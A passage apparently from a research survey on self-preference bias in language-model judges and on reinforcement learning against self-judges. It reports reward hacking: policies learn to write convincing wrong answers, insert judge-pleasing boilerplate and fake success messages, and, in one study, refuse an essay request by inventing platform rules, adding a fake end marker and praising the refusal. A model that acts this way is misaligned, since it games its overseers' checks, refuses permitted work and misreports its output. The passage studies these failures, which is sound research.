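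ratio = (error rate on the judge's own answers) / (average error rate on unrelated models' answers)

If a judge wrongly passes 15% of the failed items in its own answers and 10% of those in unrelated models' answers, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient towards everyone. The comparison keeps the judge the same and changes the author of the text, as in the control used by Roytburg and colleagues.

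Twelve judges first assessed items that a program could check. For simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, eleven had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. For code, each item was a test that the code had to pass, and eight judges were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 and the open model gpt-oss-120b about 6. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the items correctly, so its ratio compares two kinds of rare error, and a few mistakes can make it large.

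A strong programmer's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how often all twelve judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, so difficulty does not fully explain its leniency towards its own answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, where it was not clearly more lenient towards its own answers than towards others.

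Many rubric items for HealthBench's medical questions are matters of opinion, and a majority vote of five judges served as the standard. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. This extra leniency was greater for items about communication and emergency referrals than for items about accuracy. It was also greater for items that describe a fault, which is a concern for rubrics with negative weights.

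Rubrics produced much less self-preference than asking for the better of two answers on the checkable instructions. They had no consistent advantage over asking for a single overall score. In the medical ranking study, Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric of five broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, for a test on 100 questions. The rank bias was 1.26 places, almost the same as with the rubric.

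### Same model and same family

As training changes the policy, a frozen self-judge becomes a close relative of it instead of an exact copy. It therefore matters whether judges also favour their relatives. Mikhailov and colleagues examined twelve combinations of a judge and a related writer in PRIMEAPE. Only two were the same model, and the other ten came from the same family. They calculated

bias = (judge's preference for the writer − people's preference) − (control judges' preference − people's preference)

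The controls were six judges from other families. Suppose a judge prefers the related writer's answers 60% of the time, the controls 54% and people 50%. The judge is 10 percentage points above people and the controls are 4 above, so the bias is 10 − 4 = 6 points. If everyone gives valid verdicts on the same comparisons, people's preference cancels out, leaving 60 − 54. The method is therefore close to that of Ansari and colleagues, even though it uses human labels, and it shares the problem that a judge's preferences may simply match its family's style.

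Of the two models that judged their own answers, GPT-4o mini favoured its own by 10.0 points, while Llama 3.3 70B was biased against its own by 3.2. Eight of the ten same-family combinations had a positive bias of between 5.2 and 11.0 points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for answers by GPT-4, a much older model. But GPT-4o mini was biased against GPT-4's answers by 7.0 points, so judges do not always favour models from their own family.

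Across all twelve combinations, the bias averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for how natural the text sounded, but only 1.7 for safety. People had called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie, so a preference for either text would rarely be justified.

Ansari and colleagues report that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This figure includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't separately measure how much judges favour the other model in their family.

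### How much it varies

The table counts judges whose results were clearly in one direction, according to each study's significance tests or confidence intervals.

| Test | Favoured own text | No clear difference | Favoured others' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, equal-quality pairs | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Ansari and colleagues, medical answers | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Pombal and colleagues, checkable instructions | 2 | 10 | 0 |
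| Pombal and colleagues, code tests | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Pombal and colleagues, HealthBench | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues, same model only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Self-preference is common but far from universal. Seven of the 20 judges in the first row were poor judges in general. When one answer was much better than the other, they picked it less than 80% of the time, and four of them were close to guessing. Among the other 13 judges, six had a bias above +0.08, four had a bias below −0.08, and three were in between.

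The direction of a model's bias can change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself in the equal-quality comparisons. In the rubric study, it was 1.78 times as likely to mark a failed code test as passed when it had written the program as when an unrelated model had, but it showed no clear preference on HealthBench. Llama 3.3 70B was biased against its own answers in both the equal-quality comparisons and PRIMEAPE, yet had one of the largest positive excesses on MMLU. A developer can't safely assume that a judge with little self-preference on one task will have little on another.

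Larger models seem more prone to self-preference when their answers are wrong. On MMLU, the excess over stand-ins rose steadily from 2.8 to 19.3 percentage points as Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and it also rose with size among the Llama models. On MATH-500, however, every Llama model had a negative excess. Across model families, Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias.

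### From whole answers to tokens

These measurements compare a model's text with other models' text, but reinforcement learning usually compares the policy's answers with each other. If a self-judge adds 0.1 to the reward of every answer in a GRPO group, the group mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. Self-preference distorts these advantages only if the judge favours some of the policy's answers more than others. Methods that use each token's mark directly as its advantage don't cancel a uniform bias, so they would not penalise errors that the judge overlooks in its own text.

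These studies all score whole answers or rubric items, and none measures self-preference at token level. *Hard2Verify* comes closest, with an inconclusive comparison of how well models find errors in their own reasoning steps and in others'. A direct test could have people mark the errors in a model's text, then compare the share that the model finds with the share that outside judges of similar ability find.

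## Why judges favour their own text and what reduces it

Whether self-preference distorts the advantages within a GRPO group depends on its cause. If a judge gives a bonus to any text it recognises as its own, all the policy's answers may get a similar bonus, which cancels out. If the judge instead favours text it finds easy to predict, the policy's typical answers get a larger bonus than its unusual ones.

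### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They use "recognise" to mean only that a model can pick out text it generated, not that it has a sense of self. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked each model, in separate prompts, which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned versions, a model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

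Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks involving length, vowel counts and readability showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. If training on vowel counts changes both together, both may depend on something else, such as how confidently the model answers any question with two options. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

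### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the text's tokens)

A two-token text whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns a high probability.

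They used conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers. For each of six open models acting as a judge, they calculated how often the judge and the people chose an answer at each difference in perplexity between the two answers. They compared the judges with people because easily predicted text may also be better written. Four of the six judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and so did the newer Llama models in a further test. At a given perplexity difference, the same four judges chose answers at similar rates whether or not they had written one of them.

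But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. One of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, had a slight bias against its own answers, even though it favoured familiar text and found its own text more familiar. Wataoka and colleagues also couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference in their study. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity. That accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

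### Telling recognition from familiarity

Own text is usually both recognisable and familiar, so an experiment has to vary one without the other. Three comparisons would do this, provided that the texts are of equal quality:

| Comparison | If recognition is the cause | If familiarity is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Own text and another model's, with equal perplexity | The judge prefers its own | No preference |
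| Two texts by other models, with different perplexity | No preference | The judge prefers the more familiar one |
| The same text, labelled as the judge's own or another model's | Higher score with the "own" label | Same score |

Wataoka and colleagues' results cover the top two rows and support familiarity as the explanation, though the study did not strictly control for quality. Pombal and colleagues' rubric study adds evidence on the first row. The table gives the study's combined ratio for nine open models, where 1 means no self-preference, first by whether the judge recognised its own text, then for the quarter of texts that each judge found most familiar.

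| Test | Recognised | Not recognised | Most familiar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Code tests | 1.88 | 0.72 | 1.48 |

When judges compared only texts from the most familiar quarter, self-preference nearly disappeared on two of the tests but remained on code. Recognising their own programs therefore seems to affect judges' preferences even when familiarity is roughly equal. But a quarter of the texts is a broad group, and a judge's own programs may still have been the most familiar in it. A judge could also attribute a program to itself because the program looks correct, in which case the favourable judgement would lead to the recognition.

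The third comparison, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), has the clearest result. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The judges then scored these selections, which contained no text written by the models. They scored a selection 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", regardless of its actual source. For research proposals, the labels raised novelty ratings but lowered feasibility ratings.

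This shows that information about authorship can change a score, but not that judges infer authorship when there is no label. Without labels, the self-preference in the story task disappeared once Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the judges' severity, and left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On each criterion, at least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two neighbouring scores. Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity as the explanation, because each model had characteristic choices. But they didn't measure perplexity, and a model may not easily predict the words in a list of sentences it would choose.

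Labels don't always increase the bias. It fell slightly when Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names. Names may work differently from the label "your own" because a judge may not know its own name, and because a name carries a reputation.

### Changing words to hide the author

If recognition causes self-preference, hiding the author should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. A judge compared two answers with explanations, one of them its own, and had to pick the correct one. Before the comparison, another model replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. Human raters found no difference in quality.

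The table gives results for four of the nine judges. The middle column covers only cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong. The last column also includes cases in which that answer was right, so it shows the effect on overall accuracy.

| Judge | Recognised its own answer | Correct when its own answer was wrong | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 26.8% → 33.5% | −0.3% |
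| Kimi K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 28.8% → 32.2% | +2.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.2% → 72.9% | 28.3% → 31.4% | +2.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 60.6% → 63.9% | +0.1% |

Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges. The largest loss, 2.8%, was DeepSeek-V3's, one of the strongest judges. This loss is small, but so is the benefit, because after the change three of the four judges in the table still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

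Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker recognition, but the figures for Mistral Small don't fit this well. It almost never recognised its own answer, yet it chose its own wrong answer 73% of the time and improved more than the other three. Familiarity could instead explain the improvement, because replacing a word the model chose with a synonym usually raises the text's perplexity, and raises it more for the model that wrote the text than for others. The experiment therefore changes recognition and familiarity together.

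Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase the competing answer. This made both recognition and self-preference stronger. With the style now the same, the answers differed only in what they claimed, and the judge chose the claim it judged correct. Familiar style alone can't explain this result, because paraphrasing should have made the competing answer more familiar. Rewording also can't remove this kind of self-preference, since a judge that rates a wrong answer as correct will prefer it in any style.

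Hiding the author would probably help less in reinforcement learning, because the policy wrote every answer in the group. It would also interfere with token-level marks, because if the judge reads altered text, some of its quotations will no longer match the policy's tokens.

### Shared training data

A judge can also favour a different model that learned from its text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of a student model on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. They compared pairs of these students, with their two teachers as judges. If the GPT-4o student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score averages this excess across the two students.

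For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges, and 16.4% with Llama and Gemini. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was about zero, perhaps because those two judges have similar preferences. The score measures disagreement between judges, so it can't show which judge is more accurate.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

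| Relationship or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Student learned from the judge's answers | 23.6% |
| Student learned from another student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Student learned from a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| Student learned from a more distant relative | 2.8% |
| Student learned from the judge's verdicts, using DPO | 5.2% |
| Judge's answers only in the student's prompt | −2.7% |

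The DPO result is the closest to reinforcement learning, because the student learned from verdicts on its own answers instead of copying the judge's text. Its lower score suggests that training on verdicts passes on less of a judge's style, at least over one short round. A frozen self-judge is more directly connected to the policy, which starts as an exact copy of the judge.

Recognition doesn't seem to cause preference leakage. The judges identified their students' text no better than chance, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. The text therefore contained consistent traces of its teacher, which could influence a judge even if it couldn't identify the author. Familiarity might explain the leakage, since students learn to produce text to which their teacher assigns high probability, but Li and colleagues did not measure perplexity.

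Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Paraphrasing didn't help on a separate set of comparisons with human labels. The best remedy there was to estimate the judge's bias from additional examples and correct its scores, which lowered the error bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Error bias is the judge's error rate when a related model should lose, minus its error rate when that model should win. It would also fall if the correction caused more errors when the related model should win, so it doesn't measure any loss of accuracy. Choosing a judge from an unrelated family is a simpler way to avoid the problem, if the developer knows what data the policy has learned from.

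### Steering the judge's activations

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove self-preference from inside the judge. Their method, activation steering, adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations whenever it judges. One way to calculate the list is

steering vector = average activations for unbiased verdicts − average activations for biased verdicts

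If self-preference corresponds to a single direction in the judge's activations, adding a vector that points the opposite way should reduce self-preference without affecting the judge's other verdicts.

The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families voted on which summary was better. The table shows how often each intervention reversed the judge's original verdict when the judge was not told which model had written each summary.

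| Intervention | Wrong votes for itself | Correct votes for itself | Correct votes for the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, difference of averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on the panel's labels | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Steering corrected nearly all the wrong votes but also made many correct votes wrong. Suppose a judge makes 100 comparisons, with 20 wrong votes for itself, 40 correct votes for itself and 40 correct votes for the other model. The first steering vector would correct about 19 wrong votes and make about 44 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy from 80% to 55%. Fine-tuning would correct about 10 and make about 8 wrong, raising accuracy to 82%. The first vector mostly made the judge vote against itself, whether or not its own summary was better.

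Even the 97% may overstate the benefit. When people checked the panel's verdicts, they agreed with 80.2% overall but only 43.8% in the cases counted as biased. In many of those cases, the judge may have been right to prefer its own summary, in which case steering would have made its verdict worse.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

If each judge favours text that resembles its own, different judges' biases should partly cancel out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, use this idea to correct model rankings. They start from the Elo system, familiar from chess, which updates a model's rating after each comparison:

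change in rating = K × (result − expected result)

Normally, K is constant and the result is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. In UDA, a small network sets K and replaces the result with a number between 0 and 1. The network's inputs describe how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the judge would give. Training pulls the ratings based on each judge's verdicts towards the average over all ten judges, without human labels.

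On 100 new prompts, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other even more, but their correlation with people fell to 0.51. More agreement among judges therefore doesn't ensure more agreement with people, and similarity to a judge's own answer seems useful for detecting bias.

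The simple average of all ten judges did better still, with a correlation of 0.89. Unlike the average, UDA can correct a single judge once it has been trained. But it can make the best judges less accurate by pulling them towards a less accurate consensus. It can also reinforce a preference that most of the judges share, such as one for long answers. These correlations are for ratings of ten models over many comparisons. Reinforcement learning needs accurate verdicts on individual answers, which UDA's results don't measure.

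For individual verdicts, there is more direct evidence for using several judges. Pombal and colleagues had the largest judge from each of five families vote on whether answers followed checkable instructions. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and showed less self-preference, though some remained. It also took more computation, since every verdict required running five judges. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families.

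Yang and colleagues, who measured self-preference with answers of equal quality, propose a change that needs fewer resources. The judge compares the answers on one aspect of quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Because equally good answers leave no correct choice, the reduction alone doesn't show whether the judge became more accurate.

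### What familiarity would do to token scores

None of these studies tested whether familiarity affects scores for individual tokens. If it does, some consequences follow from the mathematics, but they are an inference and not an experimental result. Suppose a live self-judge scores each token as

token score = quality + k × log p(token)

where p is the policy's own probability for the token and k is a positive number that measures the judge's liking for familiar text. After "The Eiffel Tower", the policy gives "opened" a probability of 0.6 and "debuted" 0.4. Both are equally good, so set their quality to 0, and let k be 1.

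| | "opened" | "debuted" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Score | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| Advantage over the average score | +0.16 | −0.24 |

Training makes "opened" more likely, although it is no better. If training adjusts the log-odds of "opened" directly, the average update is

change in log-odds = step size × p × (1 − p) × log(p / (1 − p))

The last factor is positive whenever "opened" has a probability above 0.5, and it grows as that probability rises. With a step size of 1, ten updates raise the probability from 60% to 90%. The average score equals the negative of the policy's entropy, so training on familiarity alone is the same as training the policy to be less varied.

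With a frozen self-judge, the scores stay at −0.51 and −0.92, so the difference doesn't grow, but training still favours "opened". Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which would limit the narrowing but not remove it. If the penalty has the same weight as the familiarity term, the best policy under the combined reward gives "opened" a probability of 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%.

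Familiarity could also lead a judge to favour errors. Suppose the policy gives "Rome" a probability of 0.8 and "Paris" 0.2, and the judge correctly gives "Rome" a quality of −1 and "Paris" 0. With k = 1, the total scores are −1.22 for "Rome" and −1.61 for "Paris", so training would still favour the false word. A small enough k would reverse this result. Researchers could estimate k by having people mark the errors in a set of answers, then checking whether a judge is more lenient towards likely tokens than towards unlikely ones that people marked the same way.

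A log-ratio reward avoids this problem because it subtracts the token's log-probability without the extra context. If the context adds nothing relevant, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is 0 for both "opened" and "debuted", however familiar each word is. If a correct reference answer changes the probability of "Rome" from 0.8 to 0.2 and that of "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.8, their rewards are −1.39 and +1.39, even though the policy initially preferred "Rome".

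A false critique would still give "Rome" a positive reward if it made the word more probable. For example, raising its probability from 0.8 to 0.95 would give a reward of +0.17. The risk is greatest when the model writes the critique itself, because the same error that made "Rome" probable in the answer can also make it probable in the critique.

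## Reinforcement learning on a model's own verdicts

A judge can be accurate enough for grading and still fail as a source of rewards. If it grades 95% of a fixed set of answers correctly, its mistakes barely change the average grade. During training, however, the policy learns to write more of whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers, so the judge's accuracy on the original answers becomes a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

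The judge's mistakes matter most on problems that the policy can't solve. Suppose GRPO samples eight wrong answers to a problem and the judge accepts one of them. With a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for the rest, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the whole update for this problem comes from a single mistake.

Whether a policy finds a flaw in the judge depends on how often it already writes that kind of answer and how often the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses these two rates to predict reward hacking before training starts. In its setup, if the policy writes a flawed type of answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of those answers, the policy earns about one undeserved reward per training step, or about 300 over a 300-step run. A policy needed roughly that many to exploit a judge engineered for the study.

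Selection can expose the problem without any training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B write and judge 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. It approved about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed hidden tests. When Zhou kept one program per problem, choosing an approved one wherever possible, the approval rate rose to 88%, but only 29% of the chosen programs passed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser that rewrites prompts also exploited its judge's weaknesses, learning to open every explanation with boilerplate full of the judge's favoured keywords. A judge in that study matched human labels on 80% of the cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set.

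### Failure without self-preference

This can happen even when the judge doesn't favour its own text. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write stories, using an external reward model that had learned from human preferences. The reward model only outputs scores, so it has no text of its own to favour. Its scores kept rising during training, but the policy's results on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the last step. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

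Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the reward during training. Every five steps, another language model checked recent answers for suspicious patterns and wrote penalties for them, which an external judge then applied. The final benchmark score rose to 60.5.

Self-preference could still make a self-judge easier to exploit. The judge may already accept the errors that the policy is most likely to make, in which case the policy needs less exploration to find errors that earn reward.

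### Convincing errors in school maths

Zhou's main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school problems from GSM8K. The model had to give its answer and a short explanation in a fixed format, with its reasoning mode switched off. These restrictions kept its accuracy at about 21%, which left many wrong answers that the judge could accept. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without a reference solution. DPO then trained it to prefer the accepted answers to the rejected ones. The model was a live self-judge because it judged its own answers and was trained on those judgements, although its weights changed only between rounds.

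Zhou measured accuracy with an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw. On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's approval rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Greater leniency in the judge does not fully explain the rise, because a frozen copy of the original judge, tested on a smaller set of questions, accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was still wrong.

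As a control, Zhou ran the same training with the answer key in place of the judge. The gap between approval and accuracy stayed the same, so the judge's verdicts, not DPO, caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points. With its reasoning switched off, the policy could do little to become more accurate, and in the original run convincing the judge was the easier way to earn reward.

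Judges not used in training also accepted wrong answers. The table gives the share of the policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the policy) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

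The last row shows a strict ensemble, which accepts an answer only if judges from all three families do. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in its best run and 65% on average over three runs. It already accepted 44% before any training, so much of the weakness did not come from training. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the ensemble would have accepted about 47% after training. Zhou attributes the excess to the judges' shared reliance on how plausible an answer looks.

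With the ensemble as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A Qwen3-14B judge not used in the reward accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

The result doesn't appear every time. When Gemma 3 12B was both policy and judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs had no inflation.

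### How large the gap can get

The gap between approval and accuracy follows from two kinds of error. If a is the policy's accuracy, then

approval rate = a × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − a × (share of correct answers rejected)

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every wrong answer and rejects no correct one, so

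gap ≤ 1 − a

At an accuracy of 0.20, the gap between approval rate and accuracy can't exceed 0.80. This limit holds for any judge, because an approval rate can't exceed 1, so an experiment can't falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. An experiment can instead test how close training comes to the limit, and whether accuracy stays near its starting value, as Zhou assumes when using that value to set the limit.

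| Policy and task | Starting accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, harder variant of GSM8K, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap was large only where the policy made many mistakes. A judge with a small gap can still miss many errors. In the third row, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

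GSM8K is easy for current models when they can reason, so the low accuracy here is artificial. Zhou argues that the same conditions arise naturally when a policy works on problems near the limit of its ability. The coding results support this, since Qwen3-1.7B could reason freely there and still solved only about 30% of the problems.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the policy's if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accept only an exact match, which lowered the figure to 1.2%. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

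A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself. This gives a second bound:

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

The judge solved 93% of these problems, so it should accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. When Zhou used the hidden-answer version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

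Part of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% in the policy's restricted format. In the Gemma runs, the independent solver could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256. The reward then resembles an answer key written by a more capable version of the policy.

Answering first also requires a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding problems, it reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.378 to 0.227 but increased it for Qwen3-1.7B from 0.588 to 0.637. Even a judge that answers first may not be independent of the policy. If a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it may commit to "Rome" as a judge and then accept "Rome" from the policy. The method also requires a final answer that a program can match exactly, which most writing doesn't have.

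### Early gains and late collapse

A live self-judge can also make a policy more accurate, at least for a while. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO. After each solution, they asked the current policy "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely tracking a run that used an answer key. A frozen copy of the original model worked about as well as the live judge.

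The result probably differs from Zhou's because this policy could easily earn reward by solving the problems. It could write up to 512 tokens of working, and the run with the answer key showed that it could reach 90% accuracy.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model filled its solutions with empty claims that its answer was "the only logical conclusion", or repeated the final answer over and over. Policies trained against judges have also ended up producing empty text.

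This collapse shows why high accuracy protects only temporarily. At 90% accuracy, approval can exceed accuracy by at most 0.10, but that limit rises as accuracy falls. Zhou uses the starting accuracy as a fixed limit, which fails if training can undo what the policy has learned.

Accuracy still peaked and then began to decline when Rentschler and Roberts used frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 models as external judges. When they averaged the log-probabilities from the live self-judge and three frozen external judges, the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed again.

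A small number of correct answers prevented the collapse. For 10% of the training prompts, Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer before asking for its verdict, and accuracy remained stable. When they did this for only 1%, accuracy declined slightly.

The form of the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose that, late in training, the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for one solution to a prompt and 0.90 for another. Their rewards differ by about 0.10. On a prompt where the judge can see the true answer, it might give a correct solution 0.99 and an incorrect one 0.01, and the rewards would differ by 4.6. This algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the prompt with the true answer would have about 48 times as much influence as the one without. Standard GRPO would give the two prompts equal weight, and 1% might then be too little.

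### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. These smaller judges supplied the rewards for three policies trained on general instructions. The judges were separate from the policies, and their weights stayed fixed while the policies trained.

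Most policies trained with judges that scored without reasoning eventually received the highest possible reward, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. Penalising policies for moving away from their original versions did not help.

For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold judge (Krippendorff's alpha) before the policies were trained, and how the gold judge's scores changed during training.

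| Training judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained only on gold scores | 0.860 | Fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, also trained on gold reasoning | 0.859 | Rose |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, also trained on gold reasoning | 0.893 | Rose |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed, so accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not predict which judges would remain reliable during training.

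The policies trained with the last two judges earned high scores from the gold judge by misleading it. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits, a Llama 3.1 8B policy refused, claiming that platform rules prohibited writing text. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal and invented a policy to justify it. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge gave such outputs high scores even though its prompt warned about text designed to earn them, and more specific warnings didn't help.

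The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1. The policy had therefore learned to fool GPT-4.1 as well as the training judge and the gold judge, although GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI.

The two apparently successful judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses. If so, text that fooled them would also fool the gold judge. This would explain why the gold judge's scores for the policy fell when the policy was trained against a judge that had learned only from scores, since the policy could then exploit errors that the gold judge didn't share.

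### Self-praise and a frozen self-judge

Self-praise can also appear in text that isn't addressed to a user. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained models to simulate software environments, for example by predicting what a terminal would display after a command. A language model judge scored the predictions on five qualities, such as factuality and consistency. The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. The paper's description of the reward doesn't name the judge. The training software called the judge as a separate service, which suggests that it was external or frozen but doesn't confirm it.

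The Qwen Team combined the judge's scores with rule-based checks in a ratio of 9 to 1. It also told the judge to require exact matches for predictable content, such as the contents of a file, and hid the policy's private reasoning from the judge. The team reports that these measures were effective but doesn't give separate results for each.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, training with a frozen self-judge mostly helped. The trained policy scored 2.1 points higher than the untrained model on questions about people's intentions, 2.5 higher on sentiment and 2.0 higher on following a user's preferences, but 2.7 lower on detecting humour. The researchers used labelled validation data to choose the best checkpoint for each task, so these results would not show a collapse late in training.

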